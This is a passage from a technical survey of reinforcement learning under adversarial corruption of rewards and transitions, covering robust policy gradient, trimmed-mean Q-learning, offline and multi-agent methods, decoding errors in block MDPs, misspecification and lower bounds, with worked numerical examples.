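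√(4Aκe / (1 − γ)³),

where A is again the number of actions, e is the mean squared error of that iteration's fit, and κ is a coverage constant. With SEVER and enough data, e is of order √ε, so FPG finds a policy within order ε^{1/4} of the best. If corrupted rewards stay between 0 and 1, ordinary least squares already achieves an e of order ε, and unmodified natural policy gradient comes within order √ε. Neither result requires the learner to know ε. No algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than order ε against this adversary.

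The omitted factors are large. Suppose γ = 0.9, κ = 1, there are four actions, and a policy can earn close to the maximum value of 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for unmodified natural policy gradient is below 10 only if the adversary corrupts fewer than one episode in 4,000. For FPG, with rewards of standard deviation 1, the theorem requires that the adversary corrupt fewer than about one episode in two billion.

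The constant κ compares the distribution ν, from which the learner's episodes start, with the states that the best policy visits. In a tabular MDP, it is the largest ratio between a state-action pair's frequency when states come from the best policy and actions are drawn uniformly, and its frequency under ν. If a state accounts for 10% of the best policy's visits but only 0.1% of ν, κ is at least about 100. The learner must therefore be able to start episodes in all the important states, which is realistic in a simulator but rarely elsewhere.

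Zhang and colleagues also give a version that explores on its own by adding bonuses for feature directions that earlier policies have not covered. Its loss is of order d²ε^{1/7}, and this guarantee requires knowing ε. At ε = 0.01, ε^{1/7} is 0.52, so with d = 10 features the bound is about 52.

### Experiments with simulated robots

To test FPG with neural networks, Zhang and colleagues modified TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a widely used relative of natural policy gradient. They compared it with ordinary TRPO on six MuJoCo tasks, in which a program controls the joints of a simulated body. These tasks violate the assumptions of linearity and finitely many actions.

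The adversary corrupted 1% of the episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by a factor δ. For each algorithm, the researchers tried δ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 and used the most harmful value. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds. The filter ran four rounds per iteration and removed a fraction ε/2 of the data in each round. This version therefore takes an upper bound on ε as an input, unlike the version in the theorem.

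Without an attack, TRPO and FPG performed equally well on all six tasks. Under attack, TRPO failed completely, and δ = 64 was the most harmful value on every task. FPG under attack did as well as TRPO did without corruption. In a separate run with δ = 100 on Half-Cheetah, where the goal is to run forwards, TRPO learned to run backwards while FPG still ran forwards.

The size of δ partly explains this. When 1% of episodes have their rewards multiplied by −δ, the average reward is multiplied by 0.99 − 0.01δ, which is negative only if δ is above 99. At δ = 64, the average keeps its sign and about a third of its clean value, but the typical size of a reward (its root mean square) is 6.5 times as large. TRPO's failure at δ = 64 must therefore come from the extra noise, or from batches in which more than 1% of episodes are corrupted.

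On Humanoid, the hardest task, TRPO withstood δ = 1, 2 and 4, in line with the theory for bounded corruption. The filter detected a larger share of the corrupted data as δ grew. The experiments therefore show that filtering protects against rare, very large errors in the rewards, which are also the easiest to detect. If the learner knew the range of the true rewards, clipping the observed rewards to that range would reduce this attack to about the strength that TRPO withstood on Humanoid. The attack never changed transitions, although the theorem also covers that case.

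### Q-learning with trimmed rewards

Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates one entry after each step. When the learner takes action a in state s and reaches s', the usual update moves Q(s, a) a small way towards

r + γ · max_{a'} Q(s', a'),

where r is the observed reward. A single reward of −1,000 can therefore spoil an entry, and later updates carry the error over to other states.

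Maity and Mitra replace the reward r with the trimmed mean of all rewards observed so far for the same state-action pair (s, a). They assume that the rewards are subject to Huber contamination, with corrupted values of any size, and that the transitions are not corrupted. The true rewards need only have finite variance. The data come from a fixed behaviour policy that takes every action with positive probability, so the learner does not choose where to explore.

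The trimmed mean can still fail. Its error bound holds only with high probability, and in the rare cases where it does not hold, the estimate can be arbitrarily far off. The proof needs the table entries to stay bounded at all times. Maity and Mitra therefore add a threshold of the form

R_max + constant · σ · (√ε + √(ln(8/δ₁)/(λt))),

where t is the number of steps so far, R_max the larger of σ and the highest possible average reward, and λ the frequency of the least-visited pair. The failure probability of a single estimate, δ₁, is δ/4 divided by the total number of steps. If an estimate exceeds the threshold in absolute value, the algorithm uses 0 instead. It also uses 0 for every reward during an initial phase in which some pairs may have too little data. With high probability, the threshold never rejects an estimate after this phase.

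With ten states, five actions, equally frequent state-action pairs, a million steps and δ = 0.01, the initial phase lasts about 68,700 steps. If the rarest pair makes up only 0.1% of the visits, the phase would need 1.37 million steps, which is longer than the run, so the theorem no longer applies.

After n steps, the largest error of any entry in the table is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

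R_max / (λ^{3/2}(1 − γ)^{5/2}√n) + R_max · √ε / (λ(1 − γ)).

The first term shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate of Q-learning without corruption. The second does not shrink with more data or depend on the size of the corrupted rewards. Maity and Mitra prove that an error of order σ√ε/(1 − γ) is unavoidable, even for a learner that observes a reward for every state-action pair at every step.

The two bounds differ by a factor of 1/λ. For ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9, R_max = σ = 1 and λ = 1/50, the upper bound on the corruption term is 50, while the lower bound is of order 1. Maity and Mitra attribute this factor to the difficulty of estimating the rewards of the least-visited pair. But under Huber contamination, about the same share of each pair's data is bad, and their bound on the error of the trimmed rewards has no 1/λ in front of √ε. The factor appears only in their analysis of the updates, so a finer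 analysis might remove it.

The algorithm needs λ and an upper bound on ε as inputs. It can run without R_max and σ, with nearly the same error, if the threshold grows slowly over time. If the true rewards contain no noise, the median of each pair's rewards is eventually exact because more than half of those rewards are correct, so the √ε term disappears.

### Learning from a fixed data set

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed data set. This is the natural setting for robust estimation because it matches the strong contamination model almost exactly.

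*Corruption-robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaces the regressions in least-squares value iteration, the method behind LSVI-UCB, with robust ones. LSVI-UCB adds a bonus to encourage the learner to try uncertain actions. The offline algorithm subtracts a bonus instead, because an offline learner can't correct its mistakes and should prefer actions that the data cover well.

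"Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning" shows that a loss of order dε is unavoidable in a linear MDP of dimension d when an adversary can change a fraction ε of the data, even if it changes only rewards. The tabular case suggests why. If 50 state-action pairs each make up 2% of the data, an adversary who can change 1% of the data can corrupt half of the observations of one pair. With 2%, it can corrupt all of them, and no estimator can recover anything about that pair.

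The achievable loss depends on how well the clean data cover the problem. Uniform coverage means that the data vary enough in every direction of the feature space for the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ to be at least some ξ > 0. Single-policy coverage requires only that the data cover the directions the best policy visits, up to a factor κ. For robust least-squares value iteration with feature entries between −1 and 1, the loss from corruption is of order √d · ε/ξ under uniform coverage and √(dκε) under single-policy coverage, ignoring H. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) compare their own results with these in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*.

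When a problem has more features than trajectories, any bound containing the number of features d is useless. An alternative is to assume that only s of the d features matter, though the learner doesn't know which. With uniform coverage, a robust regression designed for sparse problems is then enough, and the loss from corruption is of order s√ε/ξ.

The substitution causes a problem under single-policy coverage because value iteration needs a bonus that covers the error at every state-action pair. Since the learner doesn't know which features matter, the bonus must allow for the worst set of 2s features at each pair separately. Tran and colleagues show with random 0/1 features that this bonus can be larger than the bonus for any fixed set. The squared bonus at most doubles in their example, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that value iteration must fail. The difference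 can be much greater when features are rarely active. If each pair has 2s active features, spread evenly over all d, the squared bonus grows by a factor of d/(2s).

The solution is an actor-critic method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Because the policy is fixed before evaluation begins, the evaluation needs to be pessimistic only about the policy's value in the starting state, so it picks the lowest such value consistent with the robust regressions. The loss from corruption is then of order H³√(κsε) with a regression that takes exponential time, and H³√(κs) · ε^{1/4} with an efficient one. Nobody knows how to carry out the evaluation step in polynomial time, even with the efficient regression. With H = 10 and κs = 40, the better of the two bounds is below the maximum value of 10 only if the adversary corrupts fewer than one trajectory in 400,000.

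### Preferences of several agents

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, build a longer procedure from robust estimators. Instead of rewards, each entry in their data contains two trajectories and, for each of n agents, a label for which of the two that agent prefers. An adversary may change a share ε of the entries. The goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. They measure failure by summing what each agent could still gain by deviating alone.

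The procedure first estimates each agent's rewards with trimmed logistic regression. It then computes optimistic and pessimistic Q-values with robust linear regression, and searches for the joint policy with the smallest estimated gain from deviating. The theorems use only the error bounds of these routines, so a better robust regression would improve the result without other changes. The estimators are therefore replaceable, whereas COBE allows the whole learning algorithm to be replaced.

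With uniform coverage, the bound on the total gain from deviating is nearly proportional to nε, but it also contains a factor of at least e^H for H steps, which is about 22,000 when H is 10. A weaker assumption, unilateral coverage, requires the data to cover one equilibrium and every policy combination in which a single agent deviates from it. The learner needs data on these deviations to tell whether any agent would gain by deviating. Under unilateral coverage, the bound is of order n√ε, plus terms that shrink with more data and computation.

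Finding the best joint policy is computationally intractable in general, so Nika and colleagues also consider coarse correlated equilibria, in which the agents can coordinate their actions through a shared random signal. For these equilibria, they obtain the same dependence on ε in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial.

### Why exploration gets in the way

All of these methods get data that covers the important states from a source such as a reset distribution, a fixed behaviour policy or a sufficiently varied data set. A learner that explores has no such source, because its own estimates determine what it observes next.

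In the two-step example, only 17 of a million episodes (0.0017%) were corrupted, but they included every observation of waiting. All 17 observations were zero, so their trimmed mean is also zero, though an enlarged bonus does help.

There may also be too little data to trim. With the failure probability that Maity and Mitra need for a million steps, the trimmed mean's error bound requires at least 44 observations of a state-action pair, and an optimistic learner often abandons an action before collecting that many.

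A learner could guarantee enough data by trying every action at a fixed rate forever. In the two-step example, grabbing in 5% of episodes would add 15,000 to the regret over a million episodes, compared with √T = 1,000. In the combination lock, even a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random would almost never reach the reward.

### Guarantees in ε and guarantees in C

If C is the number of corrupted episodes, then ε = C/T, and one can compare the two kinds of guarantee by average loss per episode. The following table compares them for a million episodes, omitting constants, logarithms and problem-size factors. The last two columns assume that there is enough data and that the coverage conditions hold.

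| Corrupted share ε | C | √T + C, per episode | C√T, per episode | √ε | ε^{1/4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.011 | over 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.101 | over 1 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

When Zhang and colleagues published FPG in 2021, they described it as the first algorithm with a meaningful guarantee for a constant share of corrupted episodes. At a constant share, the C√T term makes the bound of SUPERVISED.C useless, and the C² term for corrupted transitions does the same to the bound of Chen and colleagues. The later additive bounds, of the form √T + C, are much better at a corrupted share of 1% than √ε or ε^{1/4}, and they require no reset distribution. In the tabular MDP with ten states and five actions, however, the factor SA makes COBE's bound useless once the share reaches 2%.

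The additive bounds hold under narrower conditions in other respects. They assume rewards in a known range, or they measure corruption by its size, so a single reward of −1,000 adds 1,000 to C. The ε-based results for FPG and robust Q-learning count the same reward as one bad observation. COBE also requires a weak adversary, whereas FPG tolerates a strong one.

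## Treating a model's own errors as corruption

Measuring corruption by its size also makes it possible to handle unintentional errors. If a simplified model is slightly wrong in every episode, one can treat the model as the nominal MDP and the difference between it and the real world as corruption.

Suppose that in the two-step example, waiting leads to Good with probability 0.81 in odd-numbered episodes and 0.79 in even-numbered ones. A learner whose model ignores the episode number can treat the probability as always 0.8, with an adversary shifting it by 0.01 in each episode. By Wei and colleagues' measure, this is a corruption of c_t = 2 · 0.01 = 0.02 per episode, or 20,000 over a million episodes.

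In general, let M₀ be a simplified model for which c_t is at most ε in every episode. The learner needn't know M₀, because only the proof uses it. The total corruption C^a is then at most εT, so an algorithm with an additive guarantee has regret of order √T + εT on M₀. The value of any policy differs by at most ε between M₀ and the world, so converting this to regret in the world adds at most 2εT. The result is again of order

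√T + εT,

up to problem-dependent factors. Dividing by T gives the average loss per episode:

| Error ε | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.0011 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.0101 |

Once ε exceeds 1/√T, more data barely improves the bound. The problem-dependent factors also multiply ε, so with ten states and five actions, the tabular bound is again useless once ε reaches 0.02.

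Bounds that count corrupted episodes, like that of Lykouris and colleagues, are useless here, but bounds in C^r still give εT. Wei and colleagues can therefore recover earlier results on misspecified models, which usually contain T · max c_t. The learner doesn't need to know ε, because a fixed modelling error does not depend on the learner's random choices, so it counts as a weak adversary and COBE can search for the right budget.

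### Decoding mistakes in block MDPs

In a block MDP, the learner sees an observation, such as a camera image, instead of the state. There are finitely many hidden states but possibly infinitely many observations. Each observation can come from only one state, so a perfect decoder from observations to states exists, but the learner has to find it.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP*, combine PCID, an existing method for learning decoders, with their known-budget tabular algorithm. A decoder f has error ε if, for every hidden state s, it maps an observation from s to s with probability at least 1 − ε. When the decoder mistakes s for s', the tabular algorithm receives the same data as if an adversary had replaced s with s'. This happens in about εHT steps over T episodes, so C, the number of corrupted steps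 here, is εHT up to a logarithm.

A decoding mistake does not change the true state. Zhang (2021), in seminar slides of the same title, explains that the regret therefore counts the reward the learner's action earns in the true state, even though the learner chose that action for a different state. The mistake also adds a false next state to the data and assigns the following outcome to the wrong state-action pair, so the number of visits to a pair can be off by up to C. This is why the bonus of Wu and colleagues divides by n − C, while an ordinary bonus divides by the number of visits n.

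Under PCID's own assumptions, learning a decoder with error ε takes p/ε steps, where p is a polynomial in H, S and A. With rewards scaled so that an episode pays at most 1, the total regret is of order

p/ε + εSAHT + √(SAT).

The first two terms are equal when ε = √(p/(SAHT)). Each is then √(pSAHT), so the whole bound grows like √T. With ten states, five actions, H = 2, a million episodes and p = 1, ε is 0.0001, the decoder makes about 200 mistakes, and the first two terms are 10,000 each. With p = 10,000, both terms rise to a million, and the bound is useless until T is much larger.

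The √T rate also depends on how fast PCID learns. If it needed 1/ε² steps instead of 1/ε, the best choice of ε would be about T^{−1/3}, and the regret would grow like T^{2/3}.

### When errors grow as the learner explores

The decoder must be accurate in every hidden state, not just on average. Suppose the first step of an episode reaches the state Common with probability 0.999 and the state Rare with probability 0.001. A decoder that always mistakes Rare for Common has an average error of only 0.1% on data with these probabilities, which suggests a corruption level of 1,000 over a million episodes.

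Suppose the first step also has a second action, which leads to Rare half of the time. An optimistic learner will try this action because it has no data on it. After about 2,000 tries, the decoder has made 1,000 mistakes, which uses up the budget. If the learner plays this action in every episode, C reaches 500,000. A known-budget algorithm with θ = 1,000 then has no guarantee, and even an additive bound with the correct C is nearly useless.

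The argument fails because it applies an error measured on one distribution to data from another. The corruption level is the sum of the errors on the episodes the learner plays. Those episodes depend on its policies, which depend on the faulty data. A model's low error on old data therefore does not bound this sum.

One remedy is to assume coverability, which means that there is a fixed distribution μ such that no relevant policy visits any state more than C_cov times as often as μ does. An average error of ε under μ is then at most C_cov · ε under any of these policies. In the example, the original data put a weight of 0.001 on Rare, while the new action leads to it with probability 0.5, so the error can grow 500-fold. A distribution that gave both states a weight of 1/2 would limit the growth to a factor of two.

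### Learning the representation along the way

Another remedy is to keep correcting the decoder on the new data. Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, do this with a reduction called O2L, short for observable-to-latent. As in a block MDP, each observation comes from one hidden state, but the number of hidden states can be large or infinite. O2L runs for J epochs:

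1. A representation learner chooses a decoder φ from a class Φ, using all data so far.
2. A fresh copy of the base algorithm plays K episodes, receiving φ(x) in place of the hidden state.
3. The copy returns a policy.

At the end, O2L picks one of the J policies at random. Its risk is the average gap between the best policy's value and the chosen policy's value.

In the easier version, the learner finds out the true hidden states after each episode. The representation learner trains on one random episode from each epoch and makes at most about H · ln|Φ| decoding mistakes on these episodes in total, however large J is. An epoch has K episodes, so the average probability that it contains a mistake is at most of order KH · ln|Φ|/J. In an epoch without mistakes, the base algorithm sees exactly the true states. The risk of O2L is therefore at most

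Risk(K) + KH · ln|Φ|/J,

up to constants and logarithms, where Risk(K) is the base algorithm's risk with true states. The base algorithm needs no robustness at all. With 1,000 possible decoders, H = 10 and a risk of 0.1 after 100 episodes, about 69,000 epochs, or 6.9 million episodes, bring the second term down to 0.1 as well.

Amortila and colleagues stress that the mistake bound must hold online, that is, on data that depend on the representation learner's earlier choices. An ordinary supervised-learning guarantee is enough only under an additional condition such as coverability.

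If the representation learner never observes the hidden states, it can't count decoding mistakes. It instead chooses a decoder together with a model M of the hidden dynamics, and evaluates them by how well M predicts the next decoded state and the reward. If the decoder confuses two states, what happens next can depend on the whole history of decoded states, so the process that the base algorithm interacts with may not be an MDP.

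Amortila and colleagues therefore define robustness by comparing M with the actual process given that history. A base algorithm is CorruptionRobust with parameters α and Risk_base if, for every decoder in Φ and every model M in the class,

E[Risk on M] ≤ c · Risk_base(K) + α · E[ √( Σ_k Σ_h E[ D²( M_h(s_h, a_h), M̃_h(s_{1:h}, a_{1:h}) ) ] ) ].

Here c is a constant, and M̃ gives the true distribution of the reward and the next decoded state after the decoded history s_{1:h}, a_{1:h}. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which for two distributions p and q is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all outcomes. If the probability of reaching Good is 0.80 under one distribution and 0.79 under the other, D² is about 0.00015. All expectations are over the data the algorithm collects while interacting with M̃, so errors count only on histories the algorithm reaches.

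Let Est(J, γ) bound the representation learner's total prediction error over J epochs, including a correction discussed below. The risk of O2L is then at most of order

Risk_base(K) + γ · (K/J) · Est(J, γ) + (α² + H)/γ,

where γ > 0 is a tuning parameter. The α² comes from the inequality α√X ≤ γX + α²/(4γ), which replaces the square root in the definition with the error X itself. The representation learner can then control the sum of these errors over the epochs.

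Every algorithm is CorruptionRobust with α of order √(KH). Its output depends only on its data, so if two processes generate nearly the same data, its risk is nearly the same. For GOLF, the algorithm that keeps all value functions consistent with past data, Amortila and colleagues prove a much smaller α. Up to logarithms, they obtain

α = H^{3/2} · √(C_cov/K) and Risk_base(K) = H · √(C_cov · ln(|F||G|)/K),

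where F and G are the classes of value functions that GOLF uses. F must contain the optimal Q-function of M, and G the result of every Bellman update of a function in F. With α proportional to 1/√K, the error term is a root mean square over the K episodes, much like C^r divided by the number of episodes.

The smaller α reduces the number of epochs. Est grows like √J under the conditions below, and a risk of η requires K to be about 1/η². For GOLF, setting γ = √K and J = K⁴ gives K⁵, or about 1/η¹⁰, episodes in total. The general result needs γ = K^{3/2} and J = K⁶, which gives K⁷, or about 1/η¹⁴, episodes. At η = 0.1, ignoring all other factors, GOLF needs ten billion episodes instead of a hundred trillion.

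### No errors, because nothing was tried

A model can also predict all the collected data perfectly and still be useless. In the combination lock, a decoder could map every observation to a single state, and the model could predict that this state never changes and gives no reward. These predictions are correct until the learner enters the whole combination, so the corruption on the collected data is zero. The base algorithm correctly concludes that all policies are equally good in the model, but the learner loses almost the full reward of 1 in every episode.

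The basic argument assumed that ε bounds the error everywhere, including where the best policy goes, which excluded this case. Amortila and colleagues instead add an optimism term to the quantity that Est bounds. For each epoch, this term is 1/γ times the difference between the true optimal value and the optimal value in the chosen model. A model of the lock without any reward now has a penalty of 1/γ, so the representation learner favors models that contain a reward somewhere. The base algorithm then searches for that reward, and if it isn't there, the new data show that the model is wrong.

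The method for achieving a small Est requires coverability. The classes must also contain the true decoder, the true hidden model and a description of how each wrong decoder scrambles the hidden states. It is unclear whether the method can be implemented efficiently, because the optimism term makes the optimisation harder.

Some such assumptions are necessary even if the learner knows the hidden MDP completely. Amortila and colleagues prove this with N binary trees, each with N numbered leaves. Each episode starts at the root of a random tree, and the learner gets a reward of 1 only if it reaches the leaf with the same number as the tree. The observations shift the tree's number by an unknown amount, so there are N possible decoders. The learner has to try a large share of the shifts, which takes at least on the order of N/log N episodes.

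### Errors that shrink near the best policy

In the example with odd and even episodes, the bound of √T + εT is very pessimistic. Waiting is better than grabbing by about 0.3 in every episode, so an error of 0.01 never changes the right decision. Liu and colleagues study a condition, which they call gap-dependent misspecification, under which the term εT disappears. The condition first appeared in work on bandits in 2023.

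For a linear bandit with true average rewards f(a), the condition is that some vector w satisfies

|f(a) − ⟨w, a⟩| ≤ ρ · Δ(a)

for every action a, where Δ(a) is the gap between a and the best action. The linear model must be exact for the best action but may be quite wrong for bad ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could happen when people model near-optimal behaviour carefully and pay less attention to the rest. In an MDP, the expected sum of the errors along a policy's path must be at most ρ times the amount by which that policy's value falls short of the best.

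Let R be the learner's regret in the world and R₀ its regret in the linear model. Leaving out random fluctuations, the term εT disappears in three steps:

1. Each action adds Δ(a) to the regret and at most ρ · Δ(a) to the corruption, so C ≤ ρR.
2. The best action has the same value in the model and in the world, and the values of the learner's actions differ by at most ρR in total. Therefore R ≤ R₀ + ρR.
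3. A robust algorithm guarantees R₀ ≤ B₁√T + B₂C for some factors B₁ and B₂. Combining the three inequalities gives

(1 − ρ)R ≤ B₁√T + B₂ρR.

If B₂ρ/(1 − ρ) is at most 1/2, moving the last term to the left gives R ≤ 2B₁√T/(1 − ρ). With B₁ = 1, B₂ = 10, ρ = 0.025 and a million episodes, solving for R directly gives a regret of at most about 1,380. If the model were instead wrong by 0.025 for every action, the corruption term alone would be 10 · 0.025 · 10⁶ = 250,000. The smaller bound still holds if the errors grow as the learner explores bad actions, because the regret from those actions grows at least 1/ρ times as fast.

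The algorithm needs a corruption budget in advance, but the corruption C depends on the algorithm's own regret. Liu and colleagues choose a budget β slightly larger than the corruption that the final regret bound would allow. Suppose the corruption first exceeded β in some episode. The budget was sufficient until then, so the guarantee limited the regret and therefore kept the corruption below β, which is a contradiction. This argument requires a guarantee that holds after every episode, which COBE's base algorithms also have. Random fluctuations add another term that grows like √T.

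The guarantee must also hold against a strong adversary, because C counts only the errors at the actions the learner takes. If C were measured as it is for a weak adversary, it would be proportional to T even if the learner stopped taking bad actions.

For linear bandits, B₂ is about d, so the reduction works only if ρ is at most of order 1/d. Liu and colleagues also give a specialised algorithm that allows ρ up to order 1/√d. It eliminates actions in phases, each four times as long as the last. With ρ ≤ 1/(64√d), the model's error shifts the estimates by at most 1/32 of the largest remaining gap. Each phase can therefore halve that gap, which halves the largest possible model error in the next phase.

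If ρ is at least √(8 ln(3T)/(d − 1)), regret proportional to T is unavoidable in some problems. For d = 10,001 and a million rounds, this threshold is 0.11. The specialised algorithm's proof requires ρ to be below about 0.00016, and the reduction requires it to be below about 0.000025. The constants therefore leave a wide range, from about 0.00016 to 0.11, in which neither the algorithms' guarantees nor the lower bound applies.

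The reduction also works for MDPs that are only approximately linear, with CR-LSVI-UCB as the robust algorithm. If ρ is at most of order 1/(dH), the regret is of order H√(d³T) up to logarithmic factors, the same as for an exactly linear MDP. Liu and colleagues believe this is the first such result for reinforcement learning.

The condition is demanding because it requires the model to be exact for the best policy. If the model can also be wrong by up to ε₀ for that policy, the corruption is at most ρR + ε₀T, and the same steps leave a term of order B₂ε₀T in the regret. This term is linear in T and depends on the model's accuracy near the optimum rather than on its largest error anywhere.

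## Lower bounds and the strength of the adversary

All the additive bounds contain a term of order C, which no algorithm can avoid. Lykouris and colleagues' construction gives a loss of CH/2 against the MDPs that actually occur. A simpler attack shows that the term is also unavoidable for regret on the nominal MDP.

### A loss proportional to C

Suppose an episode passes through H states in a fixed order, whatever the learner does. Each state has two actions, and a coin toss has determined which one gives reward 1 and which gives 0. The adversary sets all rewards to 0 in the first C episodes. The learner gets no information about the coin tosses in those episodes, so it misses an average of H/2 in true reward per episode, or CH/2 in total.

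Knowing C, or even the adversary's whole plan, doesn't help the learner. The adversary doesn't need to observe the learner either. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) uses the same attack for bandits.

Learning incurs regret of order √T even on clean data. The worst-case regret is therefore at least the larger of √T and C, up to problem-dependent factors, and so at least (√T + C)/2 up to the same factors. For tabular MDPs, Wei and colleagues report that √T + C also matches the lower bound of Wu and colleagues.

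Jin and colleagues can leave the corruption of the rewards out of their bound because of their benchmark. They compare the learner with the best fixed policy on the MDPs that actually occur. Every policy earns nothing in the first C episodes, so the attack adds no regret against this benchmark.

### Transitions that change in every episode

If the adversary may rewrite the transitions in every episode, C is proportional to T and the additive bounds become vacuous. Other kinds of algorithm can handle adversarial rewards, but Wei and colleagues cite two results against an equivalent for adversarial transitions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed in 2013 that regret growing more slowly than T is computationally hard to achieve in this setting. Tian and colleagues showed in 2021 that the difficulty is also information-theoretic, so unlimited computing power would not remove it.

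A simple variant of the combination lock, different from the construction in Tian and colleagues' proof, illustrates the second point. At each step the learner is in one of two states, Left or Right, one of which is on track and the other off track. The correct action keeps the learner on track, while any other action takes it off track for the rest of the episode. The learner earns 1 if it is still on track at the end and 0 otherwise. In every episode, the adversary tosses a coin for each step to decide which state is on track.

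The policy that plays the combination in both states earns 1 in every episode. But the learner sees a random sequence of Left and Right whatever it does, so it cannot tell which of its actions were correct until it plays the whole combination. With five actions and ten steps, there are about 9.8 million combinations. If the correct one is chosen at random, every learner loses at least 948,000 on average over a million episodes.

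In the ordinary lock, reaching x₂ always means that the first action was correct, so UCBVI can find the combination one action at a time. The adversary removes this information by changing what the states mean.

Adversarial rewards don't have this effect if the transitions are fixed, because each policy's visit frequencies then stay the same. An observation at one state-action pair helps the learner evaluate every policy that visits that pair. If the transitions change too, the policies may share nothing that the learner can estimate, and in the lock the learner has to try the action sequences one by one.

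The computational difficulty remains even with full feedback, where the learner sees all transitions and rewards after each episode. The learner could then calculate the reward every policy would have received and shift weight towards the better policies. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, this standard method has an expected regret of at most √(T ln N/2) over T episodes with N policies. For ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode, the bound is about 9,000 over a million episodes, but the method needs a weight for each of 8 · 10⁶⁹ policies. According to Lykouris and colleagues, the algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also assumes full feedback and requires computation that grows with the number of policies.

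### An adversary who waits for the right action

None of these attacks requires the adversary to see the learner's random choices. An adversary who does see them can make its budget last longer. For a bandit with K arms and more than KC rounds, *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proves that a strong adversary can force regret of order KC on any algorithm.

To see where the K comes from, suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. The adversary has a budget of 100 and changes the good arm's reward to 0 the first 100 times the learner pulls it. Until then, all ten arms look the same. In the first 500 rounds, the learner can pull at most five arms 100 times or more. If the good arm's position is random, then with probability at least 1/2 the learner has pulled it fewer than 100 times and has missed out on a total reward of more than 400.

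Against a weak adversary, a learner that picks uniformly at random would encounter only about ten of the 100 corruptions. This protection comes entirely from the randomness, so a weak adversary can damage a deterministic learner as much as a strong adversary can.

The argument carries over to tabular MDPs. Suppose the states form a tree in which each action leads to a different branch, and only actions in the final states give rewards. At least half of the states are final, so the adversary can hide the good choice among at least SA/2 final choices. Any learner facing a strong adversary then suffers regret of order SAC, as does a deterministic learner facing a weak one. UCBVI with the enlarged bonus chooses its actions deterministically, so a better proof could not remove the SAC term from its bound, even for a weak adversary.

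For linear bandits, the number of features, d, takes the place of the number of arms. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that for every d there is a problem with d actions in which any algorithm, even one that knows C, has regret of order dC with probability at least 1/2. CW-OFUL matches this dependence when it knows C, with a regret bound of d√T + dC.

### The price of not knowing C

The following two theorems concern a strong adversary and a learner that doesn't know C. Let R_clean be the regret that an algorithm guarantees on uncorrupted data.

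- Bogunovic and colleagues consider two actions in two dimensions and an algorithm that guarantees R_clean ≤ T/16 with probability at least 1 − δ. They show that there is a problem in which a corruption budget of C = 2R_clean makes the regret proportional to T, again with probability at least 1 − δ.
- He and colleagues extend the result to d dimensions. Let R_clean be an upper bound on the algorithm's expected regret in every uncorrupted problem, and at most of order T. When C is of order R_clean/d, there is a problem in which the algorithm's expected regret is proportional to T.

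The proof by He and colleagues compares two situations without noise. In the first, action 1 gives a reward of 1/4 and each of the other d − 1 actions gives 1/8. Each play of one of the others adds 1/8 to the regret, so the learner plays them at most 8R_clean times in total on average. It therefore plays at least one of them, say action 2, at most 8R_clean/(d − 1) times on average. With probability at least 1/2, it plays action 2 at most 16R_clean/(d − 1) times.

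In the second situation, action 2 is the best, with reward 3/8. Whenever the learner plays it, the adversary lowers the reward to 1/8. The learner then observes the same rewards as in the first situation, so it behaves the same way and rarely plays action 2. Each corruption changes the reward by 1/4, so 16R_clean/(d − 1) corruptions add up to 4R_clean/(d − 1).

With d = 10, T = 1,000,000 rounds and R_clean = d√T = 10,000, the adversary needs about 4,400 units of corruption to make the learner lose at least 122,000 with probability at least 1/2. An algorithm that does better on clean data tries apparently bad actions less often, so the adversary needs less corruption to hide a good action among them.

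Knowing C helps because the learner can then explore for longer, accepting more regret on clean data in return for more robustness. With an assumed corruption of θ, CW-OFUL has a regret bound of order d√T + dθ even on clean data. Its R_clean/d is then at least of order θ, so the theorem rules out protection only against corruption beyond roughly θ.

The C² term that Bogunovic and colleagues find unavoidable follows from the same theorem. If an algorithm has regret of order √T on clean data, a strong adversary with a budget of about √T can make its regret proportional to T, the square of that budget. An additive bound that holds for all C must therefore include a term of at least order C², up to logarithmic factors. This lower bound applies only to algorithms with near-optimal regret on clean data.

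*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* states the general trade-off. If the regret is at most of order T^α + C^β, with 1/2 ≤ α < 1, then β must be at least 1/α. This is because the regret can be of order T when C is about T^α, so C^β = T^{αβ} must also be at least of order T. The same calculation gives β ≥ 1/α − 1 for a bound of the form T^α · C^β, so the bound is at least of order C√T when α = 1/2. The table shows the additive bounds for a million rounds, without constants and logarithms.

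| Smallest bound allowed | Regret on clean data | Corruption that makes the bound vacuous |
|---|---|---|
| T^{1/2} + C² | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| T^{2/3} + C^{3/2} | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| T^{3/4} + C^{4/3} | 31,600 | 31,600 |

A fixed corruption budget is enough to achieve all three. Ignoring d, CW-OFUL with an assumed corruption of T^α has regret of order T^α when C ≤ T^α. If C is larger, C^{1/α} exceeds T, so the bound holds trivially.

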